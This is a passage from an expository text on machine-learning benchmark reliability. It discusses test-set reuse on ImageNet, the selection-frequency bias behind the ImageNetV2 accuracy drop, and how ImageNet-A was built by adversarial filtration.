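Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested this in *ImageNot* with a dataset they made as different from ImageNet as they could, except in size. It has 1,000 classes, none of them in ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. The images come from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.8 billion captioned images from the web. For each class, a program picked the images whose captions were closest in meaning to the class's dictionary definition. Nobody checked its choices, so the labels are much less reliable than ImageNet's. A network they trained to tell images from the two datasets apart was right 97% of the time.

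Salaudeen and Hardt chose nine network designs that marked important steps between 2012 and 2022, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt, and trained each from scratch on ImageNot. An experimenter who knows the ImageNet ranking could keep adjusting the training until the designs ranked as expected. To prevent this, they gave each design the same number of tuning runs and widened the range of settings only if a model failed to train.

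The nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Accuracy was much lower on ImageNot, from about 40% for AlexNet to about 60% for EfficientNet V2, compared with 57% and 85% on ImageNet. But relative to AlexNet's accuracy on the same dataset, the improvements nearly matched, with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99. If researchers had used ImageNot as their benchmark, they would probably have recognised the same designs as improvements.

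The comparison covers only nine designs, and most differ enough in accuracy that only a large effect could have changed their order. An earlier study by Simon Kornblith and colleagues also retrained ImageNet designs on smaller, older collections and found that the rankings did not carry over cleanly to some of them, although better ImageNet models still tended to do better. ImageNot tests whether progress was real, but because it has different classes and noisier labels, its lower accuracies cannot show whether the old ImageNet scores were too high or how large any constant penalty was.

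### Why reuse did so little harm

These results need an explanation, because the theory allows so much worse. Researchers have proposed several, and they are compatible with each other.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt introduced the Ladder in 2015 as a rule for competition leaderboards. The leaderboard gives a participant new information only when a submission beats the previous best score by a clear margin. A participant therefore can't collect hundreds of tiny, lucky differences and combine them, as the attacker with the random answers did. Feldman and colleagues give the limit on the leaderboard's error as (log *k*)^(2/3) / *n*^(1/3). Leaving out constants, this is about 10 points for 1,000 submissions and 50,000 images, not much better than the worst case, √(*k*/*n*), of 14 points. For a million submissions, the Ladder's limit rises only to about 16 points, while √(*k*/*n*) passes 100 points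 and guarantees nothing.

Blum and Hardt suggested that machine-learning researchers unintentionally follow such a rule by taking up models that beat the record and ignoring the rest. This can only be part of the explanation, because a laboratory sees the exact scores of all its own experiments, including the failures, and can use them.

Mania and colleagues pointed instead to how similar the models are. Across 66 ImageNet models, they measured how often two models were both right or both wrong about the same image. This happened 85% of the time on average, compared with 62% if models with the same accuracies made independent errors. All 66 models were right about 27.8% of the images, and all 66 were wrong about 4.7%.

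Similarity between models limits overfitting. If a test set happens to contain many images that suit one model, similar models will also score too high by about the same amount, so choosing the best of them gains little. Testing a hundred near-copies is therefore like testing only a few independent models. Mania and colleagues calculated that an agreement of 85% lets researchers test at least four times as many ImageNet models at the same level of certainty. Under a stronger assumption, that some images are easy for every model and that errors on the rest are independent, the number rises to about 100 million.

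These numbers apply to models that researchers fix in advance. Mania and colleagues proved that similarity also helps when researchers choose models based on earlier results, but only if the models they might have tried are similar enough, which is hard to check. In practice, they did find high agreement among 20 CIFAR-10 networks designed by a program that adapts its search to earlier results. The networks agreed with each other on 97.5% of the images and had an average accuracy of 96.8%.

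Recht and colleagues had raised the related possibility that researchers would test only a small number of networks, however many were possible. Nearly all the models came from similar training algorithms run on the same training images, and researchers discarded any that did not fit those images well.

Feldman and colleagues showed that the number of classes also matters. An attacker learns less from each score when there are more classes, because a wrong answer reveals the right one if there are two classes but rules out only one possibility if there are 1,000. They proved that an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the labels needs at least *m* times as many submissions, up to a constant factor, to gain the same advantage on a test with *m* classes as on one with two, as long as the number of submissions is not too large.

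They also tried to overfit to ImageNet on purpose. Their attack started from the predictions of a ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 75.1% and submitted 5,200 sets of answers to the validation set. Using the predictions only as a starting guess raised accuracy by 0.42 points. Restricting the attack to the 10,000 images about which the network was least confident increased the gain to 1.44 points, and also limiting it to the network's two best guesses for each image increased the gain to 3.0 points. The worst-case formula gives 32 points for that many submissions.

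A deliberate attack with thousands of submissions inflated the score by about a quarter of the accuracy that the networks lost on ImageNetV2, and well-meaning researchers would find it difficult to inflate it that much by accident. A cleverer attack might inflate it more, and the limit that Feldman and colleagues proved does not cover attackers who start with a good model. Their explanation also works less well for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, which have only ten classes.

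Yadav and Bottou explained why rankings last longer than scores. When two classifiers take the same test, the digits that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better, and only the disagreements count. Let *n*₁₂ be the number of digits that only classifier 1 gets wrong and *n*₂₁ the number that only classifier 2 gets wrong. Classifier 1 is reliably worse if

*n*₁₂ − *n*₂₁ ≥ *z* √(*n*₁₂ + *n*₂₁)

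where *z* is about 1.7 for a single comparison at 95% confidence and grows slowly with the number of comparisons.

In their example, classifier 1 gets 200 of 10,000 digits wrong and classifier 2 gets 170 wrong. Forty of the errors are classifier 1's alone and ten are classifier 2's alone. The difference is 30 and the square root of 50 is about 7, so classifier 1 is worse by more than four standard errors. This result would hold even if it were one of 4,545 such comparisons on the same digits. The individual error rates become unreliable after far fewer experiments. After only 50, the margin of error on classifier 1's 2% error rate is half a percentage point either way, too wide to distinguish it from classifier 2's 1.7%.

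This explains why the error rates in the MNIST table shifted slightly and the order hardly changed. It also explains the stable ranking on ImageNetV2, but not the size of the drop there.

Nobody has established how much each of these mechanisms contributed. Recht and colleagues found little evidence for preferring one over another, and Mania and colleagues thought several probably work together. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which also describes the ImageNot experiment, still calls it unclear why benchmarks should give reliable rankings "despite the extreme incremental use" of many of them.

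### Where overfitting does appear

Reuse is more harmful when a test set is small or when a computer does the tuning. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) analysed automatic searches for the best training settings, using published studies that had recorded both the score that guided each search and the score on separate test data. About 40% of the searches overfitted at least slightly to the score guiding them, which the paper calls overtuning. These searches cover many datasets and kinds of model, so they are weak evidence about a benchmark with 50,000 test images, but they show that the optimistic result for ImageNet does not always hold elsewhere.

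In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, wrote a set of new arithmetic word problems called GSM1k, modelled on GSM8k, a widely used test of school-level mathematics. Several families of language models scored noticeably lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about as well on both sets. Part of the reason seems to be that some models had trained on text containing GSM8k problems or close copies of them. A model can then repeat an answer from memory, which inflates its score even if nobody has tuned it on the test. The ImageNet networks of 2018 had little opportunity to memorize test answers, because they learned from a fixed set of 1.28 million training images that did not include the validation set.

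## How much of the ImageNet drop came from how the images were picked?

Test-set reuse explains at most a small part of the drop on ImageNetV2, so most of it must come from a difference in the photographs. Recht and colleagues searched Flickr much as ImageNet's makers did and inspected every image they kept. Their choice of 10,000 images from the 208,145 candidates left the most room for a difference. They based that choice on selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who marked an image as showing its class.

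### Three test sets from one pool

The MatchedFrequency version matches the selection frequencies of the old validation set class by class, because classes differ widely in how often workers select their images. African elephants tend to have frequencies between 0.8 and 1.0. The class "nail" means the metal fastener, but workers often confused it with fingernails, so its old validation images had much lower frequencies. For each class, the researchers sorted the old images into five bins by selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. If 40% of the old goldfish images had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images came from that bin. When a bin ran out of candidates, they moved to the next higher one, which affected 0.8% of the images and made the set slightly easier.

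They also drew two other test sets of 10,000 images from the same pool. For Threshold0.7, they sampled ten images per class from those with a selection frequency of at least 0.7. For TopImages, they took the ten images per class with the highest frequencies. They checked both sets by hand, as they had done with MatchedFrequency. These are the results, with accuracies in per cent and changes in percentage points:

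| | Old validation set | MatchedFrequency | Threshold0.7 | TopImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean selection frequency | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Average change in top-1 accuracy | | −11.8 | −3.2 | +2.1 |
| Average change in top-5 accuracy | | −8.2 | −1.2 | +1.8 |
| PNASNet, top-1 | 82.9 | 72.2 | 80.2 | 83.9 |
| ResNet-152, top-1 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 75.3 | 80.3 |
| ResNet-50, top-1 | 76.1 | 63.3 | 72.7 | 78.1 |

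Average top-1 accuracy is 14 points higher on TopImages than on MatchedFrequency, although both sets consist of Flickr images whose labels the researchers had checked, and in both, more than 70% of workers on average judged that an image matched its label. Accuracies on the old validation set also span roughly 14 points across the neural networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and two small networks designed to match its accuracy. The choice of images therefore changed the scores about as much as progress in network design did between 2014 and 2018. ResNet-50 scores higher on Threshold0.7 than PNASNet, one of the best networks of 2018, does on MatchedFrequency.

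The spread also affects comparisons between networks and people. In 2014, GoogLeNet's top-5 error rate was 1.7 points higher than the best human annotator's, while the choice between MatchedFrequency and TopImages changes top-5 accuracy by ten points. So a claim that a network has passed human accuracy on ImageNet applies to one particular selection of images.

Recht and colleagues took the spread as a sign that classifiers are brittle, in that networks that do well on easy photographs do badly on slightly harder ones, even when the labels are right. They calculated that they could have built a set with still lower accuracies from correctly labelled Flickr images that, on average, more than half the workers had selected. They did not know what made the harder images hard, but suggested object size, photographic filters or unusual poses as possible causes.

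The table does not entirely fit this reading. If selection frequency measures how easy an image is, a set with the same frequencies as the old one should be about as easy. MatchedFrequency had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the old validation set, yet networks were almost 12 points less accurate on it. Threshold0.7 had a much higher average, 0.85 compared with 0.71 for the old set, and networks were still three points less accurate.

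### Why matching on a noisy score picks harder images

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced the mismatch to noise in how the researchers had measured selection frequency. An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would tick it. About ten workers judged each candidate, so its observed frequency was a noisy estimate of the true one. The noise could cause a mismatch even though it was as likely to raise a score as to lower it.

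Noise in the scores causes a problem when researchers use them to choose images. The old validation images were already in ImageNet before anyone measured their frequencies for this study. The new images were chosen for the test set based on their measured frequencies, so a poor image had a better chance of getting in if the ten workers who rated it happened to be generous.

Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins. Every coin in pile A is rigged to land heads, and every coin in pile B is fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and picks the coins from pile B that, like those in pile A, landed heads all ten times. About one fair coin in a thousand will do so. The chosen coins have the same recorded flips as the rigged ones, so no analysis of those flips could tell them apart. Another ten flips would show that the chosen coins are fair.

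The same happens with photographs because ImageNet's makers had already thrown out most of their weaker candidates, while the Flickr pool still contained its weaker images. If an image from each group has an observed frequency of 0.75, the Flickr image is more likely to be a poor one that scored high by chance.

The effect can be large, as in this invented example. Suppose that every image has a true frequency of either 0.5 (poor) or 0.8 (good), and that 900 of 1,000 Flickr candidates are poor, compared with 100 of 1,000 ImageNet images. The chance that exactly eight of ten workers tick an image is 4.4% for a poor image and 30.2% for a good one. About 40 poor and 30 good Flickr candidates will therefore get eight ticks, compared with about 4 poor and 272 good ImageNet images. If a researcher replaces an ImageNet image with a Flickr image that also has eight ticks, a poor image will replace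 a good one more than half the time.

### How large the bias is in a simple model

Engstrom and colleagues also calculated the bias exactly for a simplified version of the procedure. They modeled the true frequencies with beta distributions, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Beta(*a*, *b*) has mean *a*/(*a* + *b*). In their example, the ImageNet images follow Beta(3, 2), with a mean of 0.6, and the Flickr candidates follow Beta(2, 2), with a mean of 0.5.

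To match the two groups, a researcher accepts each candidate with a probability proportional to the ratio of how common its score is in ImageNet to how common it is on Flickr. If the researcher knew the true frequency *s*, this ratio would be 2*s*. With ten workers, the researcher sees only the number of ticks, *k*, and the ratio becomes (*k* + 2)/7. An image with true frequency *s* gets 10*s* ticks on average, so its average ratio is (10*s* + 2)/7.

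For a poor image with *s* = 0.2, the correct ratio is 0.40 and the actual ratio is 0.57, so it gets into the new set 43% more often than it should. For a good image with *s* = 0.9, the correct ratio is 1.80 and the actual ratio is 1.57, so it gets in 13% less often than it should.

With *n* workers per image, the finished set turns out to be a mixture of the distribution that the researcher wanted and the unfiltered Flickr pool:

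matched set = *n*/(*n* + 4) × ImageNet distribution + 4/(*n* + 4) × Flickr distribution

The 4 is the sum of the two parameters of the Flickr distribution, 2 + 2. With ten workers, the matched set is 71% ImageNet and 29% Flickr, and its mean true frequency is 0.714 × 0.6 + 0.286 × 0.5 = 0.571 instead of the intended 0.6. With five workers the mean is 0.556, and with 40 it is 0.591. No finite number of workers gives an exact match. The number of images does not appear in the formula, so adding workers per image improves the match but collecting more candidates does not.

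In Engstrom and colleagues' example, the mean frequency falls short by only 0.03, but 29% of the images in the matched set are no better than the unfiltered pool. In the data Recht and colleagues collected, networks scored 20.8 points lower on the whole Flickr pool than on the old validation set. If the real matched set were also 29% unfiltered Flickr images, accuracy on it would be about 6 points lower for that reason alone. This is only a rough estimate, because Engstrom and colleagues chose the two beta distributions for illustration and did not fit them to the data.

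### Measuring the frequencies again

Measuring the images again should reveal which ones scored high by chance the first time. Engstrom and colleagues used nearly the same task on Mechanical Turk. Each grid contained ten old validation images and ten ImageNetV2 images of the same class, 22 other Flickr images, and six images from other classes to check that workers were paying attention. Forty workers judged each image.

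The original ImageNet validation images had a mean selection frequency of 85.2% and the ImageNetV2 images 80.7%, each with a margin of error of 0.1 points. The ImageNetV2 images were 4.5 points lower, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured them as two points higher, at 73% against 71%.

Both sets scored much higher than before, so the two experiments differed in more than the number of workers. Engstrom and colleagues admitted only workers with at least 95% of their previous tasks accepted, paid them about twice as much, shuffled the order of the images and prevented anyone from judging the same image twice. Their grids also contained more images that showed the class. They argued that these changes should affect both sets equally, because workers could not tell old images from new ones.

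They also looked for the bias in the original data, where none of these changes could play a part. They ran three tests:

- They repeated the matching with fewer workers. With ten workers the accuracy gap was about 12 points, and with five it was 14. The gap was still shrinking at ten workers, with no sign of levelling off.
- They matched images using the judgements of five workers and measured them using the judgements of the others. The new set had a mean frequency of 0.71 according to the workers used for matching, the same as the old validation set, but only 0.69 according to the rest.
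- They removed from the Flickr pool every image that fewer than two of four additional workers had ticked, and then matched as before. The resulting set had almost the same observed frequencies as the one drawn from the full pool, but accuracy on it was about three points higher. If matching worked as intended, the quality of the starting pool would not matter.

These tests are strong evidence that the bias exists in the original data, but they give no reliable estimate of its size. Ten workers per image are too few for the corrections that follow, and the two-point difference between 0.71 and 0.69 is less than half the 4.5 points in the new measurement. Engstrom and colleagues note that the difference in means is a poor guide to the loss of accuracy. If half the workers had been careless and ticked nothing, the difference in means would halve but the images would be just as hard.

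### Correcting the accuracy gap

Engstrom and colleagues used three methods to estimate how well more than 100 networks would do on ImageNetV2 if its images had the same true frequencies as the old ones. Without any correction, the networks' accuracy was on average 11.7 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the old validation set.

Their simplest method reweights the images. They grouped the ImageNetV2 images by how many of 40 workers had ticked them, and measured each network's accuracy in each group. Then they averaged these accuracies, weighting each group by its share of the old validation set. For instance, if images that all 40 workers ticked make up 30% of the old set and 20% of the new one, that group counts for 30%. This cut the gap from 11.7 points to 5.7.

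Reweighting by observed frequencies is a form of matching on a noisy score, so it suffers from the same bias, though less with 40 workers than with ten. The jackknife, a statistical method, estimates the remaining bias from how the result changes when one worker's judgements are left out. If the estimate from *n* workers has an error of *c*/*n*, leaving out one worker raises the error to *c*/(*n* − 1), a change of *c*/(*n*(*n* − 1)). Multiplying this change by *n* − 1 gives *c*/*n*, the error to subtract. With this correction the gap fell to 4.6 points. The actual error shrinks slightly differently from *c*/*n*, which probably makes the jackknife correct too little.

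The last method models the true frequencies directly. Engstrom and colleagues assumed that the frequencies in each dataset follow a mixture of three beta distributions, and that each worker ticks an image with probability equal to its true frequency. They fitted the mixtures to the observed ticks, then fitted a smooth curve of how a network's accuracy rises with true frequency. Combining the curve with the frequencies of the old images gave a gap of 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

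| Estimate | Remaining gap (points) | Share of the original gap |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 | 100% |
| Reweighting by observed frequency, 40 workers | 5.7 | 49% |
| Reweighting with the jackknife | 4.6 | 39% |
| Model of the true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 | 31% |

On the last estimate, the choice of images accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points. Each step down the table relies on stronger assumptions. The jackknife requires the error to shrink in a regular way, and the last method requires the curves to have roughly the right shape. But simple reweighting removes half the gap without extrapolating beyond the 40 workers. The last estimate hardly changed when the researchers used somewhat fewer workers or more than four times as many parameters. Its margin of 1.5 points covers chance variation in which images were sampled, but not an error shared by every version of the model.

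### How the correction affects the case against overfitting

For the networks that Engstrom and colleagues tested, the correction also lowers the slope of the line relating new accuracy to old accuracy from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09. A slope clearly above 1 had been one of the main arguments against overfitting. After the correction, one network's lead over another on the old images stays about the same size on the new ones. That still contradicts the simplest kind of overfitting, in which leads would shrink markedly, but a little overfitting remains possible. At the lower end of the margin of error, with a slope of 0.92, a lead of 20 points on the old images would become 18.4 on the new ones.

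The correction also strengthens the case that test-set reuse inflated scores only a little. The remaining 3.6 points combine the effects of reuse and any other differences between the photographs, and the data do not separate the two. If the new images are no easier than the old ones in other respects, reuse can have inflated the average score by at most about 3.6 points, rather than 11.7. Even that much is unlikely, since the deliberate attack by Feldman and colleagues gained only 3.0 points.

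ImageNetV2 has more hard photographs than its makers intended, and networks get more of those wrong, so the correction does not show that networks cope well with harder photographs. Engstrom and colleagues agree with the original study that accuracy is sensitive to selection frequency, but they disagree about what the 11.7-point drop measures. Recht and colleagues thought the two test sets were nearly equal in difficulty and did not know why networks did worse on ImageNetV2. After the correction, the difference in difficulty explains most of the drop.

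Whether to adjust for difficulty depends on the question. The corrected gap is the right measure of whether ImageNet scores hold up on new photographs of the same kind, just as a researcher who repeats a drug trial for a disease of old age has to match the patients' ages to compare the results. The corrected gap is less useful for predicting how a classifier will do on photographs that nobody has filtered for clarity, because their selection frequencies may differ from ImageNet's.

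### Limits of the correction and later use of ImageNetV2

Engstrom and colleagues name two sources of bias that they left out. Their model treats workers as interchangeable, but some tick more images than others whatever the grid shows, which adds noise to the observed frequencies and probably hides more of the bias. The workers of 2010 to 2012 may also have judged images by somewhat different standards from those of later workers. The old images have met both groups' standards and the new images only the later ones, so an old image may be more likely to be a clear example of its class than a new image with the same frequency today. Correcting for this would require more detail about the original labelling than is available. Both omissions suggest that the true remaining gap is smaller than 3.6 points.

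Other researchers soon took up the explanation. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) describes both the original account and the correction in its notes on datasets. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) and *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) also mention statistical bias in image selection as the source of the shift. All three papers are on other subjects, describe the bias briefly, and add no new measurements of it. The figure of 3.6 points still rests on one team's survey of workers and one statistical model.

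Three of the four researchers who made ImageNetV2 also co-wrote *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), which compares 204 ImageNet models on several new test sets. The paper still treats ImageNetV2 as a natural distribution shift, and its main text does not discuss the correction. It argues that a perfectly robust classifier should have no substantial accuracy gap between ImageNetV2 and the original test set, since people score about equally well on both. This is compatible with the finding that the new images have lower selection frequencies, because an image can be slightly less obvious to a worker scanning a grid of 48 and still be recognisable to someone who looks at it carefully.

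The bias matters little for most of what Taori and colleagues wanted to know. They judged each model by whether it did better on ImageNetV2 than other models with the same score on the old set. Harder images lower the scores of all the models, so one that does unusually well still stands out. The bias matters much more to anyone who quotes the 11.7-point drop as the amount by which ImageNet scores overstate accuracy on similar photographs.

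Some of the remaining gap could also come from wrong or ambiguous labels. *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset by Model Consensus* (2021) used the combined predictions of several networks to look for faulty images in the MatchedFrequency set and proposed relabeling 292 of the 10,000 images and removing another 524.

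## What happened on photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong?

ImageNetV2's photographs turned out harder than its makers intended, but Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected hard photographs on purpose. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, they gathered images from the web, ran a classifier on them and kept only those it got wrong, a method they called adversarial filtration. The resulting natural adversarial examples are unaltered photographs that reliably fool classifiers. A widely used network scored about 2% on ImageNet-A, one of their two test sets. The other, ImageNet-O, tests whether a network becomes less confident when a photograph shows something outside its list of classes.

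Hendrycks and colleagues argued that ImageNet's test images are mostly simple, clear close-ups, and that a network can get many of them right for the wrong reasons. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network may answer "cow" mainly because the image shows a green pasture. Removing the photographs that a network classifies easily also removes those it gets right through such shortcuts. Researchers had already filtered language tests in this way, but they removed only the easiest examples, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues kept only the hardest.

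### Building ImageNet-A

The test set uses 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen so that confusing any two would be an egregious error. Mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier reveals less about a classifier's faults than mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. The set leaves out rare classes such as "snow leopard", products that had changed a lot since 2012, such as "iPod", common backdrops such as "valley", and overlapping groups such as "bee", "honeycomb" and "bee house".

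They then downloaded photographs that web users had tagged with these classes. The main sources were Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a website with millions of user-labelled animal photographs. ImageNet's own test set was too small, because the filter would have removed every image in some classes.

The filter consisted of two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. One had further training on the 200 classes alone, and the other had to choose its answer from those 200. Each network classified ten crops of every photograph. The researchers deleted a photograph if either network got any crop right. They also deleted near misses, where either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.

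The researchers limited each confusion to 15 images because common ones, such as Persian cat and lynx, would otherwise have dominated the set. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then chose clear photographs that showed only one class. Building the two test sets took several months, and ImageNet-A contains 7,500 images.

The researchers downloaded 81,413 dragonfly photographs from iNaturalist. Filtering with the two networks left 8,925, and limiting repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452. The students kept 80, although they could have found hundreds more with more time.

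ImageNet-A looks very different from ImageNet. The Fréchet Inception Distance, a common measure, compares two collections of images by the features a neural network extracts from them, and is 0 when the features have the same distribution. It is about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test sets, and about 50 between ImageNet-A and either of them. The researchers estimated that their students could still classify about 90% of the images in ImageNet-A.

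### Accuracy on ImageNet-A

DenseNet-121, which was not used to filter the images, classified 2.2% of ImageNet-A correctly. Random guessing would score 0.5%, and networks usually reach 90% or more on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes.

Hendrycks and colleagues then tried three ways of raising the score: altering the training images, adding training data and changing the network's design. These are the top-1 accuracies on ImageNet-A, in per cent:

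| What they changed | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (new ResNet-50, trained from scratch) | ResNet-50 | 2.17 |
| Adversarial training | ResNet-50 | 1.68 |
| Cutout | ResNet-50 | 4.4 |
| Mixup | ResNet-50 | 6.6 |
| CutMix | ResNet-50 | 7.3 |
| Pre-training on Places365 | ResNet-50 | 1.56 |
| Pre-training on ImageNet-21K | ResNet-50 | 11.41 |
| More layers | ResNet-152 | 6.05 |
| Redesigned building blocks | Res2Net-50 | 14.59 |
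| Redesigned blocks and more layers | Res2Net-152 | 22.4 |
| No convolutions | DeiT-base | 28.2 |

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist adversarial examples, slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A. Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels, while CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another. CutMix did best of these methods, but it gained only about five points. Repainting the training images in the style of artworks, so that networks rely less on texture, added 0.13 points, though it had greatly improved accuracy on artificially corrupted images.

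Pre-training, which means training a network on one dataset before training it on another, did not help when the first dataset was Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K, the full ImageNet database, raised accuracy by nine points with roughly ten times as much data. The researchers also continued training a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A and tested it on the rest, where its accuracy stayed below 2%. That was only about 30 images per class, so the experiment shows that a few examples are not enough to learn to recognise such photographs, but not whether thousands would be.

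Changes to the design helped most. DeiT-base is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates every patch to every other, whereas the other networks in the table use convolutions to build their answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Its 28.2% accuracy can't be attributed to design alone, because its training included Mixup and other strong alterations of the images.

### What a score of 2% measures

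A score of 2% on ImageNet-A does not mean that a network would be wrong about 98% of photographs in ordinary use. Anyone can build a test set on which an imperfect classifier scores 0% by collecting enough photographs and keeping only the ones it gets wrong. For dragonflies, the filter discarded 89% of the downloaded photographs because the networks got at least one crop right or came close, and the final 80 images are about one in a thousand of the original pool. The limit on repeated confusions also makes rare mistakes look as common as frequent ones, so ImageNet-A doesn't show which failures are the most frequent.

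Surprisingly, networks that took no part in the filtering also failed on ImageNet-A. If DenseNet-121 made mistakes independently of ResNet-50, it would have done about as well on ImageNet-A as on other photographs from the same websites. AlexNet, which has a much older design, scored 1.77%, and the retrained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%. The retrained network's score also rules out the kind of selection effect that Engstrom and colleagues found in ImageNetV2, where images got in because of a lucky measurement. If the filter had mostly caught accidents of one training run, a network from a second run would have classified many of the images correctly. The shared errors fit the finding by Mania and colleagues that ImageNet models tend to be right and wrong about the same images. This overlap was not guaranteed, because in one language test the errors of BERT, a language model, did not reliably carry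 over to a weaker model.

Stronger networks made fewer of the same errors. Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ordinary images of the same classes and found a sharp bend at ResNet-50. Weaker networks scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among stronger ones, each additional point on the ordinary images went with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A, compared with about one on ImageNetV2. Selecting images that ResNet-50 got wrong would produce this pattern, because weaker networks tend to fail wherever ResNet-50 fails, while any network that improves on ResNet-50 does so partly on the kind of image selected. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) likewise had to fit separate lines on either side of ResNet-50's accuracy, and the fit predicted the scores of low-accuracy models poorly.

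Taori and colleagues concluded that adversarial filtration produces a test that is hard for existing models of a certain kind, but not necessarily harder in general. They pointed to Swag, a filtered test of common-sense reasoning in language. When it appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, BERT scored 86%. Scores on ImageNet-A took longer to rise, but by 2020 a network trained on a far larger collection of images had reached 83.7%.

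The choice of filtering model can also affect comparisons between networks. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) filtered language tests and ran 18 pre-trained models on them. Filtering disproportionately hurt models built on the same base as the filter, and the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter.

The same problem appears with images. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, collected images from existing test sets that CLIP got wrong. CLIP is a zero-shot classifier, meaning that it learned from pairs of images and texts and picks the class whose written name fits the image best, without training on ImageNet's classes. These are its accuracies and ResNet-50's on the two filtered sets, in per cent:

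| Test set | Network used as filter | ResNet-50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | ResNet-50 | 0.21 | 71.28 |
| ImageNet-Hard | CLIP | 14.74 | 1.86 |

Each network ranks last on the set it helped to build. The two sets also differ in other ways, since ImageNet-Hard has 1,000 classes and includes sketches and artificially corrupted photographs. But all 68 models from the related OpenCLIP family scored below 16% on ImageNet-Hard, while EfficientNet-L2, a large network outside that family, reached 39%. On ImageNet-A, some of the advantage of designs such as Res2Net and DeiT over ResNet-50 may likewise come from differing from the network used as the filter rather than from being better in general.

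Keeping only the photographs a classifier gets wrong also concentrates labelling mistakes. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 downloaded photographs have the wrong label and that a classifier is right about 90% of the other 990. It gets 99 of those wrong and will usually disagree with all 10 wrong labels, so the share of faulty labels rises from 1% in the pool to about 9% among its apparent errors. This share is higher for a better classifier. Taesiri and colleagues removed 2,280 of 13,630 images from ImageNet-Hard after people had reviewed doubtful labels, and still estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were noisy. ImageNet-A therefore needed its review by hand.

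### What the networks got wrong

Hendrycks and colleagues looked at tens of thousands of candidate photographs and described several kinds of mistake. Networks applied some labels too broadly, using "sundial" for metal objects, "harvestman" (a long-legged relative of spiders) for thin lines radiating from a point, and "tricycle" for bicycles and even circles. They also relied heavily on colour and texture. One network confidently labelled a photograph "banana" but classified it correctly once its colours were changed.

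Other mistakes came from relying on things that often appear next to an object. Networks associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. Predictions could also be unstable. For different pictures of a swimming alligator, networks predicted "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

These descriptions are the researchers' impressions from browsing, and they did not count how often each mistake occurred. They illustrated some of the mistakes with heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer. A heatmap can suggest that a network responded to the background, but a better test is to remove the background and see whether the answer changes.

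### Distracting backgrounds and small objects

*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared ImageNet-A photographs with ordinary ones, starting with stingrays and red foxes. The ImageNet-A photographs had more cluttered backgrounds, stranger settings and often much smaller objects. For example, ImageNet's stingrays are mostly in water, but some in ImageNet-A lie on the shore. The researchers then made heatmaps for 100 random images. In about 70% of the photographs that the network got wrong, the highlighted area did not overlap the object.

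They first used object detectors, which are programs that draw boxes around likely objects and classify the contents of each box. They trained these on ImageNet photographs that came with boxes and took the most confident label as the answer. They also had ten volunteers crop the objects by hand. These are the accuracies on ImageNet-A, in per cent:

| Network | Whole photograph | With detector | Cropped by hand |
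|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 25.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9 | 22.3 | 34.8 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1 | 45.7 | 49.3 |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7 | 54.0 | 59.6 |

AdvProp is a training method that adds adversarial examples to the training images. The ResNet-50 row slightly overstates the effect of cropping, because the images were filtered to ones ResNet-50 got wrong. Its score on the original framing was therefore near zero, and almost any change could only raise it. ResNeXt-101 was not used to filter the images, and cropping still raised its accuracy by 29 points.

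Detectors usually receive larger images than classifiers do, so Li and colleagues also tested classifiers on enlarged photographs. Accuracy rose to only 3.9% for ResNet-50 and 7.4% for ResNeXt-101, so enlargement cannot explain most of the gain from detectors.

Cropping has a similar complication, because it removes the background but also makes the object fill more of the network's input. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues sorted the crops by size and fed them to ResNet-50 at roughly their scale in the original photograph. Accuracy was 16.9%, compared with 25.2% when they enlarged every crop to the standard size. By this estimate, removing the background accounts for about 17 points and enlarging the object for about 8. Small objects gained the most from a larger scale. For the 868 crops about an eighth as wide as the standard input, doubling the size raised accuracy from 7.6%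 to 27.5%.

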